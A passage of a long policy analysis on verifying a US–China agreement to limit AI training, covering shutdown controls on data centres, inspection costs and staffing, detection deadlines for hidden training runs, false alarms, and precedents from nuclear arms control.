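Suppose Chinese leaders think losing their new chips would be a tenth as bad as American domination. If a shutdown were certain to prevent domination, they should act once they think the chance of domination exceeds 10%. If a shutdown would work only half the time, they should wait until that chance exceeds 20%. Now suppose the economy depends so heavily on AI that losing the chips would be half as bad as domination. With the same 50% chance of success, they should never act. Plan A's threat would therefore weaken as AI became more useful, which is also when a race would be most dangerous.

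Kokotajlo wants a shutdown to have serious consequences, because otherwise governments would shut down each other's computing over trade disputes. He accepts that they might then fail to act against a moderate risk. In that case, he says, the United States could bet that no one would shut down its computing and build superintelligence while everyone else hoped for the best. He still prefers this to the present race, since the world would have had several more years to prepare, and he thinks governments would act if they were frightened enough. But they would have to judge the danger accurately, and the evidence would probably be ambiguous.

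The two countries would also lose different amounts. In Plan A's story, the United States has 35% of the world's computing in 2040 and China has 20%. Each also keeps some chips in storage, where the shutdown can't reach them, in the proportions that existed before the deal. Davidson calculates that if both sides carried out their threats, the American advantage would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1, so China would have a strong reason not to carry out its threat first. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that the American economy may depend more on AI chips, in which case China might gain by wrecking both sides' computing. Negotiators could adjust the number of stored chips to make the losses more equal, but neither government could measure the military and economic losses well.

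Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems, rather than politicians, decide to destroy data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable but also make false alarms disastrous. If both sides had such a system, each with a 1% chance per year of acting by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years would be about 18%. No evidence from existing detectors suggests that the error rate would be even that low.

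A narrower control seems more promising. If each code covered one building, China could stop the site with the forbidden run without stopping the chips that serve American hospitals and banks. The smaller loss would make the threat easier to believe, but it would also make misuse more tempting, so the agreement would have to restrict when a government could withhold a code.

### Misuse and theft of the controls

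The power to stop a rival's data centres would be useful in many disputes unrelated to AI. China might threaten to withhold codes during a crisis over Taiwan, or an unstable American president might do it in anger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that officials in both countries would see this risk as more concrete than the danger from superintelligence, and would object to the deal because of it.

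Fear of retaliation gives some protection, and Kokotajlo relies on it, but it works badly against a leader who is reckless or thinks the other side has more to lose. A dispute procedure would help. The critique cites the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed on a way to settle disputes without relying only on their relative power. A Plan A author replied that the team was willing to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even their loosely organised version would improve on the present. An agreement could, for instance, require a government to name the site and publish its evidence before withholding a code, though the delay would have to be short.

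Someone who stole the Chinese signing key could forge codes and keep American chips running after China had tried to stop them, so the American government would be the most likely thief. A criminal or a third country that wanted to cause damage would instead try to block genuine codes. Splitting the key among several offices would make it harder to steal, and backup delivery routes would make the codes harder to block, but both measures add people and equipment that someone could corrupt.

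More countries would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within American reach and some within China's, neither country could stop all of them alone. Davidson worries that China and Europe could then build superintelligence together and that the United States could not prevent it. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who should get a control. He would give one to each major power but not to North Korea.

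### Copied weights

Turning off a data centre does not erase the model inside it. A company that expected a shutdown could copy the weights and take them to another building. Davidson thinks a government that had cheated successfully for even a few days might keep its new model and algorithms and begin the next race with a decisive lead.

However, a model is much less useful without chips to run it. If a country had 10,000 times as much computing in 2040 as in 2030 and fell back to its 2030 stock, it could run only one copy of a given model for every 10,000 it could run before. It would also need a long time to train a successor. Plan A's slow outgoing connections and searches of people leaving the sites would make it harder to copy a model out, at least while the host still allowed these measures. A shutdown can therefore slow down a cheating country that already has a better model but can't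 take the model away, so it works best against a training run that hasn't finished.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and some cloud services in the region failed. The attacks showed that large commercial data centres are vulnerable to attack. Their equipment needs continuous power and cooling, and buildings that size are hard to hide or protect.

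The strikes are weaker evidence for deterrence by sabotage. Iran was already at war, so they don't show that a government would attack a data centre in peacetime to stop a training run. They also didn't destroy a country's AI computing. Damaging a few buildings would not stop a project with chips at many sites, and the United States and China can defend their territory better than the Gulf states can.

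The strikes are more directly relevant to Plan A's siting measure. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the campus planned for Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to more than 6 million H100s. American companies would operate part of the campus, which is within range of a hostile state. Companies are therefore already willing to put a lot of computing in an exposed third country when the money and electricity are available. But the Gulf states suffered damage in someone else's conflict, and a government asked to host Plan A's data centres would probably take that into account.

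### Whether the leader would accept

A government that expects to win the race has the least reason to let a rival switch off its computing. If American leaders believed they were two years from superintelligence and China was four years away, Plan A would require them to give up a decisive lead and also let China switch off their computing. They might still agree if they feared losing control of the technology themselves. Plan A depends heavily on that fear, and it puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5–20%.

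Davidson raises another objection from the American side. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up in computing and could read all the published research. If the deal then collapsed and neither side carried out its threat, China would be in a much better position to win than it is today.

China has more reason to want limits because it is behind in AI, but its leaders might not agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up would have little reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history. The best time for a deal may be when both governments are unsure who will win.

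A decisive lead may also be worth less than it appears. The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear vulnerability will persist whatever AI does. If he is right, a country with superintelligence would still risk destruction by trying to conquer a nuclear power, so the leader has less to gain by racing and the follower has less reason to attack data centres in desperation. AI Frontiers, by contrast, lists advanced missile defences among the weapons that superintelligence might provide. Such defences would revive the fear behind the ABM Treaty, and a government might act on that fear years before anyone knew whether the defences worked. In either case, nuclear weapons cannot replace a shutdown control, because a threat to start a nuclear war over one illegal training run would not be believable.

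### Managing without a shutdown control

Sanctions are the most familiar alternative. The United States could cut off chips and chipmaking equipment, and China could restrict rare earths and electrical transformers. These measures would slow a violator's next project more than its current one, because it would already have the chips it was using. Smuggling would weaken them further. Sanctions suit smaller violations, such as a late declaration or a refused visit, for which neither side would consider a shutdown.

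Each side could also threaten to resume training if the other cheats. This works well for a country with plenty of chips. If China secretly used 10,000 H100s for 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, an American company with 100,000 could do a run of the same size in about 12 days. The threat would be much less useful to China, which has far fewer chips and could not catch up with a large American run. Resuming the race would also bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

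Davidson's preferred alternative is to stop building new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Countries would then have no large stock of new chips to misuse if the deal failed, and would need time to build one. He also argues that governments could easily switch to Plan A's approach later by allowing more chips, whereas persuading them to destroy valuable data centres would be very hard.

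Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers to limit algorithms, since nobody can uninvent one. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. He argues that spare computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient designs, and that better algorithms would help hidden projects. Davidson accepts the last two points and isn't sure which approach is safer.

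The case for a new shutdown control is weak if its only purpose is to enforce the ban on undeclared runs. One illegal run of 10²⁶ operations would not give either country a decisive advantage, so sanctions and the right to resume training may be enough, especially if the agreement also limits the growth in computing. The case is stronger if the agreement lets both countries build enough computing to reach superintelligence within weeks of withdrawing. Negotiators who want to allow that much growth should have working shutdown controls in place first.

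## The people, money and preparation time needed

Nobody has built a shutdown control that two rival governments would both trust, and most of the proposed monitoring equipment exists only as designs or laboratory prototypes. If the United States and China signed an agreement next month, they would have to start with inspectors, satellites and paperwork.

### How long the equipment would take

According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a "crash program" might make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year. Covering more computing would take one to three years of intense work. Devices outside the chips, such as network recorders, might need only several months of focused effort. New security features inside the chips would take several years.

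*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a preparation time for each verification method. Inspectors could visit data centres immediately, and governments could set up a register of chips in less than a year. Engineers could also fit a secure processor beside each existing chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. This equipment would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. Secure features in new chips are at least two years away, and factories would then need more than a year to make enough of these chips to replace a large share of those in use.

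Baker and colleagues list conditions that must be met but give no dates. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation. The technical layers depend on solving problems such as designing tamper-proof server enclosures and building small clusters that both sides can guard.

Plan A allows one to two years to develop its monitoring technology, a figure that also appears in an outside summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). In Plan A's story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and start training larger models again in January 2030, so most of the development would have to happen before the deal. In *Plan A*, a blog post suggesting further research, Larsen (2026) says the plan doesn't depend on restarting then, because the pause could continue until both governments trusted their protections. However, the two governments would still need, to some extent,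 to agree eventually on whether anyone can steal model weights.

These estimates differ partly because they describe different jobs. A year may be enough for a few sites that a small team can watch closely, but not for a whole country's computing. Any plan that needs new chips also has to wait for factories to make them. Preparation time also depends on the expected opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes a state that may spend billions of dollars on cheating, and aims to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Equipment that only had to catch a careless company could be ready much sooner.

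All the estimates run from the start of a serious effort. If governments had begun when the *Mechanisms* paper came out in November 2024, the secure processors could be in production by now. But in 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that most of the promising verification technologies did not yet have working prototypes.

### What replacing the chips would cost

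Published sources give fewer cost figures than dates. In one example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion if existing chips turned out to be too insecure to rely on. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023.

The extra cost could be much lower, because operators replace their chips every few years anyway. Governments could require secure chips only in new purchases, but it would then take years for most of a country's computing to have them. Adding devices to existing chips would probably be quicker and cheaper. Equipping the same 4 million chips would cost $4 billion, assuming $1,000 per chip.

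### A schedule

The schedule below combines these estimates. It starts when both governments commit staff and money, which they could do before signing anything.

| Time from the start | What could be working | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Declarations of the largest sites, satellite checks, first visits and interviews | Agreeing on the sites, arranging visas and escorts |
| Months, up to a year | A full chip register, counts at listed sites, seals, cameras and the first recording devices | Training inspectors, testing the devices and letting each side examine them |
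| One to three years | Secure processors beside existing chips, and recorders at most large sites | Mass production and access to every rack |
| Several years | New chips that both sides trust, and a jointly run data centre | Replacing old chips and solving security problems |

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues follows a similar order. It sets milestones for bringing chip clusters under monitoring at day 10, day 100 and year 2.

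The INF Treaty suggests that the early steps are realistic. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, about a month after signing the treaty, and the agency's inspectors were working in the Soviet Union by July. But the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk was not in regular use until more than two years after the signing. Having a network recorder ready within a few months is therefore a best case, and an agreement should not depend on it.

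The jointly run data centre is the hardest item to schedule. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that construction could plausibly start immediately, but finds no publicly known solution to some of the security problems. Negotiating the terms could also take longer than construction. For example, a neutral country might host the centre, and each side might keep the right to wipe the centre's memory in an emergency.

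### Which delays more money would shorten

Money would help most with prototypes. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost more than $3 million. IFP says an ideal cluster for developing verification equipment would cost perhaps tens of millions. A university group can't afford to buy such equipment and break it. Shared clusters would let several teams try different designs at once, and governments could order parts for the best designs before negotiations finished.

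More money would also speed up the search for security flaws. Baker and colleagues report that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for finding even a critical hardware flaw, while a government that wanted to cheat could pay a team of specialists for years. Larger rewards would attract more people to look for the same flaws on the inspectors' behalf, though no amount of testing can prove that none remain.

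A larger budget would barely shorten other delays. Chip factories can make only a limited number of chips a year, and buying priority for secure ones would displace other orders. More money also can't resolve whether Beijing would accept a processor designed in California or who would guard the shared data centre. Officials can work on these questions now at very little cost.

### What existing inspectorates cost

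The yearly budgets of international inspectorates are small compared with the cost of AI hardware. The figures in this table are rounded. Euro budgets are converted at $1.15 per euro, and the American agency's budget is adjusted for inflation.

| Organisation | Staff | Yearly budget in 2026 dollars | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards department | About 900, including fewer than 300 inspectors | $200 million | Checking nuclear material and facilities |
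| OPCW | About 500, including about 100 inspectors | $100 million | Chemical inspections and support for members |
| Test-ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) | About 300 | $130 million | Running a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests |
| US On-Site Inspection Agency, mid-1990s | Several hundred | Around $200 million | Inspecting abroad and escorting foreign inspectors at home |

All four together would cost about $630 million a year. The 50,000 H100s in the report's example of a single data centre would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 per chip.

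The comparison has limits. The three international bodies share their costs among well over 100 countries, whereas the United States and China would probably pay for most of a bilateral system themselves. The budgets also leave out what hosts spend on escorts, lost working time and hiding equipment that inspectors don't need to see. The test-ban organisation spent about $1 billion building its network, in addition to the cost of running it.

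### How many inspectors

Suppose China declares 200 sites, and eight American inspectors visit each one four times a year for five days. That comes to 32,000 inspector-days:

200 sites × 4 visits × 8 people × 5 days = 32,000

If each inspector spends 150 days a year in the field, the United States needs about 213 inspectors.

This may be too few inspectors, because 150 field days a year is a heavy load for one person. IAEA inspectors together spend around 14,000 days in the field each year, or roughly 50 days each. They also have to plan visits, write reports and analyse results. At 50 days each, the American team would need 640 inspectors, more than twice as many as the IAEA has for the whole world.

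The number of inspectors also depends heavily on the rules. If the agreement allowed only 20 short-notice visits a year, as the INF Treaty did at first, six inspectors working 150 days each could do all the fieldwork. If the minimum size for a declared site were so low that China had to list 1,000 sites, quarterly visits would take more than 1,000 inspectors.

Permanent teams need far more people. Stationing 30 inspectors at each of the 50 largest sites takes 1,500 inspectors. If each works 220 days a year and the team covers three shifts a day, about six are on duty at each site at a time. Six inspectors can watch the exits and check repairs, but they cannot follow everything that happens in a large data centre.

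The two approaches can be combined. With permanent teams at the 50 largest sites, the other 150 sites would need 24,000 inspector-days of visits, or 160 inspectors at 150 field days each. Including the permanent teams, the total would be 1,660 inspectors. The IAEA's safeguards department has roughly three employees for every inspector and spends about $220,000 per employee. At the same rates, the American system would employ about 5,000 people and cost $1.1 billion a year. China would need a similar organisation to inspect American sites, and probably a larger one, because the United States has more computing.

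Reliable seals, cameras and recorders would pay for themselves quickly at this scale. If they let each permanent team shrink from 30 people to 10, the United States would need 1,000 fewer inspectors and save at least $220 million a year, several times the cost of the prototyping cluster IFP describes.

Recruiting staff might be harder than paying them. In 1988 the On-Site Inspection Agency could draw on military officers and linguists and train them within months to measure missiles. People with similar backgrounds could learn to count servers and check seals, but analysing a training log or finding a disguised workload takes specialists whom AI companies pay very well.

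*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that inspectors who see secret data might be barred from working for any government or major AI company for several years afterwards. In extreme cases, they might have to live and work in isolation for years. The Oxford researchers consider isolation unworkable in most situations, but even the employment ban would deter applicants.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

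Governments can test equipment together before they agree on a treaty, or while a signed treaty awaits ratification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for 16 years. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. Seismologists could estimate the size of a test from the shaking it caused, but the estimate depended on the local rock. An explosion in Kazakhstan produced a stronger distant signal than one of the same size in Nevada.

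In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests on site. Soviet scientists attended a test in Nevada in August, and Americans attended one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Both sides also recorded the shaking at distant seismic stations, so they could compare the two methods.

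The experiment gave the negotiators measurements from both test sites and showed that foreign scientists could work beside a nuclear weapon without learning its design. In June 1990 the two governments signed a detailed verification protocol that included both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment was only one reason they reached agreement, since relations were improving rapidly and both leaders wanted a deal, but it meant the negotiators were writing rules for equipment that both sides had already used.

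An AI version could be much less sensitive, because neither government would have to reveal a secret model or accept any limit on its AI. American scientists could take a recorder and power sensors to a small Chinese cluster, and Chinese scientists could do the same in the United States. A one-megawatt cluster would hold about 700 H100s. The hosts would run harmless published models, hide a few training runs among the permitted work, and see how many the visitors found. Each side could then take apart the other's devices.

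### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists spent much longer preparing for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included scientists from both Cold War alliances. The group could keep working in years when negotiations on a ban had stopped, because its task was to design a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data, not to decide whether governments should ban tests.

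The group ran three large technical tests, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Dozens of countries sent readings from their seismic stations, first mostly as short summaries and later as full recordings. The tests exposed practical problems, such as incompatible data formats and too much work for the analysts. When formal negotiations began in 1994, the diplomats already had a design, operating stations and a trial data centre near Washington. They finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

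Two decades of technical work made the nuclear test ban verifiable, and the resulting network has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But the treaty has never taken effect, because countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

AI researchers can't spend 20 years on preparation, because a detector trained on today's chips and models may fail on the next generation. Seismologists didn't have this problem, since the physics of earthquakes doesn't change. An AI group would have to repeat its tests with new hardware every year or two. It could still copy the most useful feature of the seismologists' arrangement, a permanent mandate that didn't depend on progress in the political talks.

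### Who pays for research in 2026

By IFP's count, which it calls optimistic, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. IFP gives no total for spending, but staff costs offer a rough guide. At an assumed $300,000 each for salary and overheads, these people would cost about $15 million a year, less than the ideal prototyping cluster might cost.

Much of the published work comes from research institutes and universities, including RAND, MIRI and Oxford. Some governments and companies have begun to take part. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests using security features in chips. They see government AI institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as possible funders of the remaining work. IFP doubts that industry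 will fund this work alone, because most of the technology is too far from being a product.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 request for tools to pace AI development. IFP turned it into specific proposals:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would lead a verification consortium with AI companies. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, but that would cover all its work.
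- The consortium would provide shared hardware for experiments and build a pilot data centre in which outsiders could verify the computing.
- Philanthropists would fund prizes. In the most ambitious contest, teams would make mock agreements about small clusters and win money for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated.
- DARPA and the National Science Foundation would start research programmes. IFP's model is Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests.
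- Intelligence agencies would improve their ability to find foreign computing, since an early agreement might have to rely on them.

The contest could provide the missing test of a complete system. Even without a treaty, companies could use the equipment to show one another that they were following a shared safety rule, such as leaving certain virus research out of their training data.

*Verification for International AI Governance* also suggests some low-cost steps. Governments could start tracking AI chips, let their scientists discuss verification with foreign colleagues, and keep new AI data centres away from secret military sites. Choosing a separate location is much cheaper before construction, because afterwards a government might have to move either the chips or the weapons before it could admit inspectors.

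IFP also wants Washington to use its official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Its report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Those controls might give Washington more bargaining power, but they would also give Chinese officials reason to suspect that any American request to count their chips was meant to help enforce the controls.

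## Judging whether cheating would be caught in time

An inspection system can find every violation and still fail because it finds them too late. If American analysts established in June that China had finished a forbidden training run in March, China would already have the model. Designers of an agreement therefore have to compare two lengths of time:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

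The United States detects a violation when an analyst notices something suspicious, and confirms it when inspectors rule out innocent explanations. It then has to decide what to do and carry out its response. If all of this takes longer than China needs to gain the advantage it seeks by cheating, the agreement has not protected the United States, however good the evidence is.

### Nitze's standard

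The test comes from Cold War arms control. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the INF Treaty, called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. During the START I talks, Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, considers the combined test the closest thing to an official American standard. In an AI agreement, one undeclared run slightly above 10²⁶ operations might not matter much, but a new one every month would show that China was ignoring the ban.

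In 1988 Nitze told senators that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. He credited the treaty's clear wording as well as the inspections.

Whether a violation is significant depends on what the violator already has. Ford, a former US arms control official, gave the example of China secretly making material for 30 extra warheads when it had perhaps 200 to 300. That would not have upset the nuclear balance, but material for one or two bombs would matter a great deal in a country that had none.

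The advantage a country could gain from a hidden training run depends on how much computing others are using openly. A hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would give China little advantage if American companies were openly training models with 10²⁸, but it might produce the best model in the world if both countries had stopped training. A pause therefore needs better verification than an agreement that bans only undeclared runs.

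### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have quantified a similar idea. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The agency also estimates *conversion time*, how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

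In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set detection deadlines that roughly follow these conversion times. Inspectors could take longer in countries where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity.

| Material | Conversion time | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
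| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The deadline for metal is three to four times the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still detect cheating too late. The real gap is smaller, because the conversion time doesn't include moving the material or assembling the bomb.

An AI agreement would need its own significant quantity, which would be hard to choose. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing would give a country a decisive advantage, and the amount changes as training methods improve.

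### How long a hidden run would take

The time for a run of any given size is easier to calculate. Take the hidden project of 500,000 H100-equivalents in Plan A's story, and suppose each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 40% of its full 16-bit speed:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (500,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A run ten times larger would take about 289 days. The project would pass the ban's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under six days, so no realistic system could stop it at the threshold. The agreement can still work if the advantage from cheating comes only from much larger runs.

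If American analysts reviewed all their evidence on China every quarter, China could start the 29-day run the day after one review and finish it two months before the next. The 289-day run, started on the same day, would still be under way at each of the next three reviews.

Suppose that after noticing the run, the United States needs 10 days to arrange and complete a visit, 14 days to decide on a response and 7 days for the response to take effect. These 31 days are longer than the 29-day run, so the response would come too late even with daily reviews. The estimate is also optimistic, since the Soviet government took six years to admit the violation after American satellites spotted the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

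If China starts the larger run just after one review, the next three fall on about days 91, 182 and 273. The first two leave enough time to stop the run, but the third leaves only 16 days, which is too few. If there is an independent 50% chance of detecting the run at each review, the chance of stopping it is therefore 75%.

Inspectors would have to notice the preparations to catch the smaller run. The IAEA takes this approach in its 2022 glossary, where it measures the time available from the first step toward a bomb, such as removing material from a declared store, to the end of the path. If China needed a year to move chips out of declared sites, American analysts would have about 13 months in all, and four more quarterly reviews. But they would get no such warning from chips that China hid before the agreement took effect.

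### What more efficient training does to the deadline

Better training methods shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after one year the hidden project could produce the same model in about 10 days instead of 29, and the larger one in 96 days instead of 289.

The table adds the longest possible wait for a review to the 31 days for confirming, deciding and responding. This assumes that a review always detects a run in progress.

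| Model | Training time | Quarterly reviews (122 days) | Monthly reviews (61 days) | Weekly reviews (38 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, today | 29 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Larger, today | 289 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Larger, after one year | 96 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| Larger, after two years | 32 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also stop covering the smaller model after about a year and a half. Mauricio Baker points out that a threshold should ideally change as efficiency improves, to keep covering dangerous work.

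Lowering the threshold makes the run illegal again without slowing it. To keep the smaller run from taking less than 29 days, inspectors would have to be sure that China was hiding no more than about 167,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 56,000 after two. Their count would have to become three times as accurate every year, and even the accuracy needed at the start may be unattainable.

The schedule for checks depends on how fast efficiency improves, which is uncertain. The time needed for the larger run would fall below three months after about 6 months if efficiency grew tenfold a year, after 13 months if it tripled, and after 20 months if it doubled. A hidden project would also have to learn the new methods to benefit from them. If American companies use the same methods openly, an old level of capability gives China less of a lead, though it could still be dangerous in itself. An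 agreement should therefore schedule a recalculation of both the threshold and the frequency of checks at least once a year.

### False alarms

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. The IAEA usually accepts a chance of 5% or less that a statistical test will show material missing when none is. If American analysts tested China's chip account every quarter with a 5% false alarm rate, they would have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and an 87% chance in ten years. Weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year. Testing 200 sites separately every quarter would produce about 40 false alarms a year.

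Analysts can reduce false alarms by reacting only to larger discrepancies, but they will then miss more real cheating. Suppose a chip count gives them a 95% chance of noticing a hidden project and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they do the count weekly and want only one false alarm in ten years, each count gives them about a 65% chance of noticing the project. Repeating the count helps less than it seems to, because an error in the original sales records will affect every count.

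Most alarms may be false even when the test is good. Suppose China has a hidden project in 2% of quarters, and the test has a 90% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a quarter without one. Over 1,000 quarters, the test would raise 18 real alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of alarms would be real. If a second, independent test of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance that the alarm was real would rise to 87%.

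A government would therefore usually be wrong to shut down Chinese data centres after the first alarm. It is worth spending several days of the available time to confirm the alarm, and the agreement should allow for this.

### What to settle before the evidence is ambiguous

Even good evidence may not show whether anyone broke the rules. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). None of the three had joined the treaty, so nobody could tell from the missiles alone whether the Soviet Union had violated it.

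An AI agreement could easily produce a similar dispute. A Chinese company might sell its chips to a Malaysian firm it secretly controls, and China might stop declaring them. The two governments should agree on how to treat such cases before either has an interest in a particular outcome. The last column of the table gives possible rules.

| Question | Why it could cause a dispute | Possible rule |
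|---|---|---|
| Who declares chips held abroad? | Each country says the other is responsible | The owner's home country declares them, including chips that its companies control through others |
| What justifies a visit? | The host demands proof of a forbidden run first | A broken seal, missing logs or a large gap in the chip count is enough |
| How long can the host take to explain? | Officials keep promising an answer next week | Three days, followed by a visit |
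| What happens to the chips meanwhile? | The run continues while diplomats argue | The host switches off the suspected site until inspectors finish |
| Who decides whether there was a violation? | A joint council splits evenly | Each government decides for itself after a fixed deadline, but has to publish its reasons |
| Which response is allowed? | One side treats a late form like a hidden data centre | A list of responses for minor, repeated and serious violations |

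The IAEA already has a version of the rule on visits. It treats refused access and damaged seals as anomalies even if nobody has shown that material is missing.

Switching off the suspected site would help most, because it would halt any prohibited work there. China would then gain nothing by delaying an inspection, and American leaders would have less reason to act before they were sure. The rule would have to include compensation for false alarms and a limit on how often either side could use it. The rule also works only if the host obeys, so a refusal should count as a serious violation.

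The procedure should start with a private question to the suspected violator. If the violation is accidental, raising it will usually be enough, according to The Foreign Service Journal. A deliberate violator has to see that cheating will do it more harm than good, and the other side can only guess how the violator has weighed the harms and benefits.

Deadlines matter because a forum for complaints doesn't guarantee answers. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with their nuclear agreements. *The Verification Issue*, a 1980s Heritage Foundation critique, said arms control supporters had been wrong to expect satisfactory responses there.

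### Three inspections or seven

Governments can't calculate how much uncertainty to accept; they have to make a political judgment. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks stresses that both numbers were such judgments and that neither came from a technical expert.

Experts could not have settled the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose seismologists recorded 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that might have been explosions, and five of them were secret tests. Three inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 55% chance. An official who thought secret tests would gain the Soviet Union little might accept a 28% chance, while one who expected them to produce a decisive new weapon would reject even 55%.

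The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five inspections might not have produced a complete ban. The treaty they signed banned only tests in the air, under water and in space, which each government could detect without entering the other's territory.

Later American governments also disagreed about what could be verified. The Bush administration concluded that nobody could effectively verify a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. The Obama administration then accepted negotiations that required effective verification, but Ford complained in 2009 that it had not explained why the earlier conclusion was wrong.

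New START caused a similar argument. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010), formerly the State Department's top verification official, argued that the treaty was not effectively verifiable. She wanted judgments of effectiveness to consider the other side's record, the danger of cheating and the difficulty of responding. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

An American president would face the same kind of choice over AI. Experts could report that a system had a 75% chance of stopping a 289-day run, but the president would have to decide whether that was enough, and opponents would point to the 25% chance that it would fail.

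### The American case against relying on verification

David Sacks, one of President Trump's main AI advisers, thinks the United States could not check whether China kept a promise about AI. He contrasted this with the Cold War on Fox News in September 2026, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

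Dodge and Hochberg expect that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also think inspections cannot work, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack without any visible change in the equipment. They say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that contains this passage, and they edited it.

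Employees, courts and newspapers would probably expose American cheating, so China could judge American compliance well even without inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg also make a strong point about enforcement, citing Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew about the violations but did not punish them, so faster detection would not have helped.

The argument about inspections is weaker against a ban on large undeclared runs. It shows that nobody can count a model's uses, but inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing those chips did. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips. That policy also depends on knowing where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe current enforcement as leaky.

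Technical trials could test Sacks's claim that verification is impossible. American scientists could look for training runs that Chinese hosts had hidden at a small declared site. US intelligence agencies could test their ability to find undeclared sites by searching a friendly country for data centres whose locations only its government knew. If they found nearly all the large ones within weeks, Sacks's claim would be much harder to defend. If they missed many, supporters of an agreement should concede the point. Trust would take longer to build, through years of Chinese compliance with smaller promises, such as reporting incidents on time.

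### Chinese fears of a permanent American lead

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that limits on AI would keep their country behind. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to the Associated Press.

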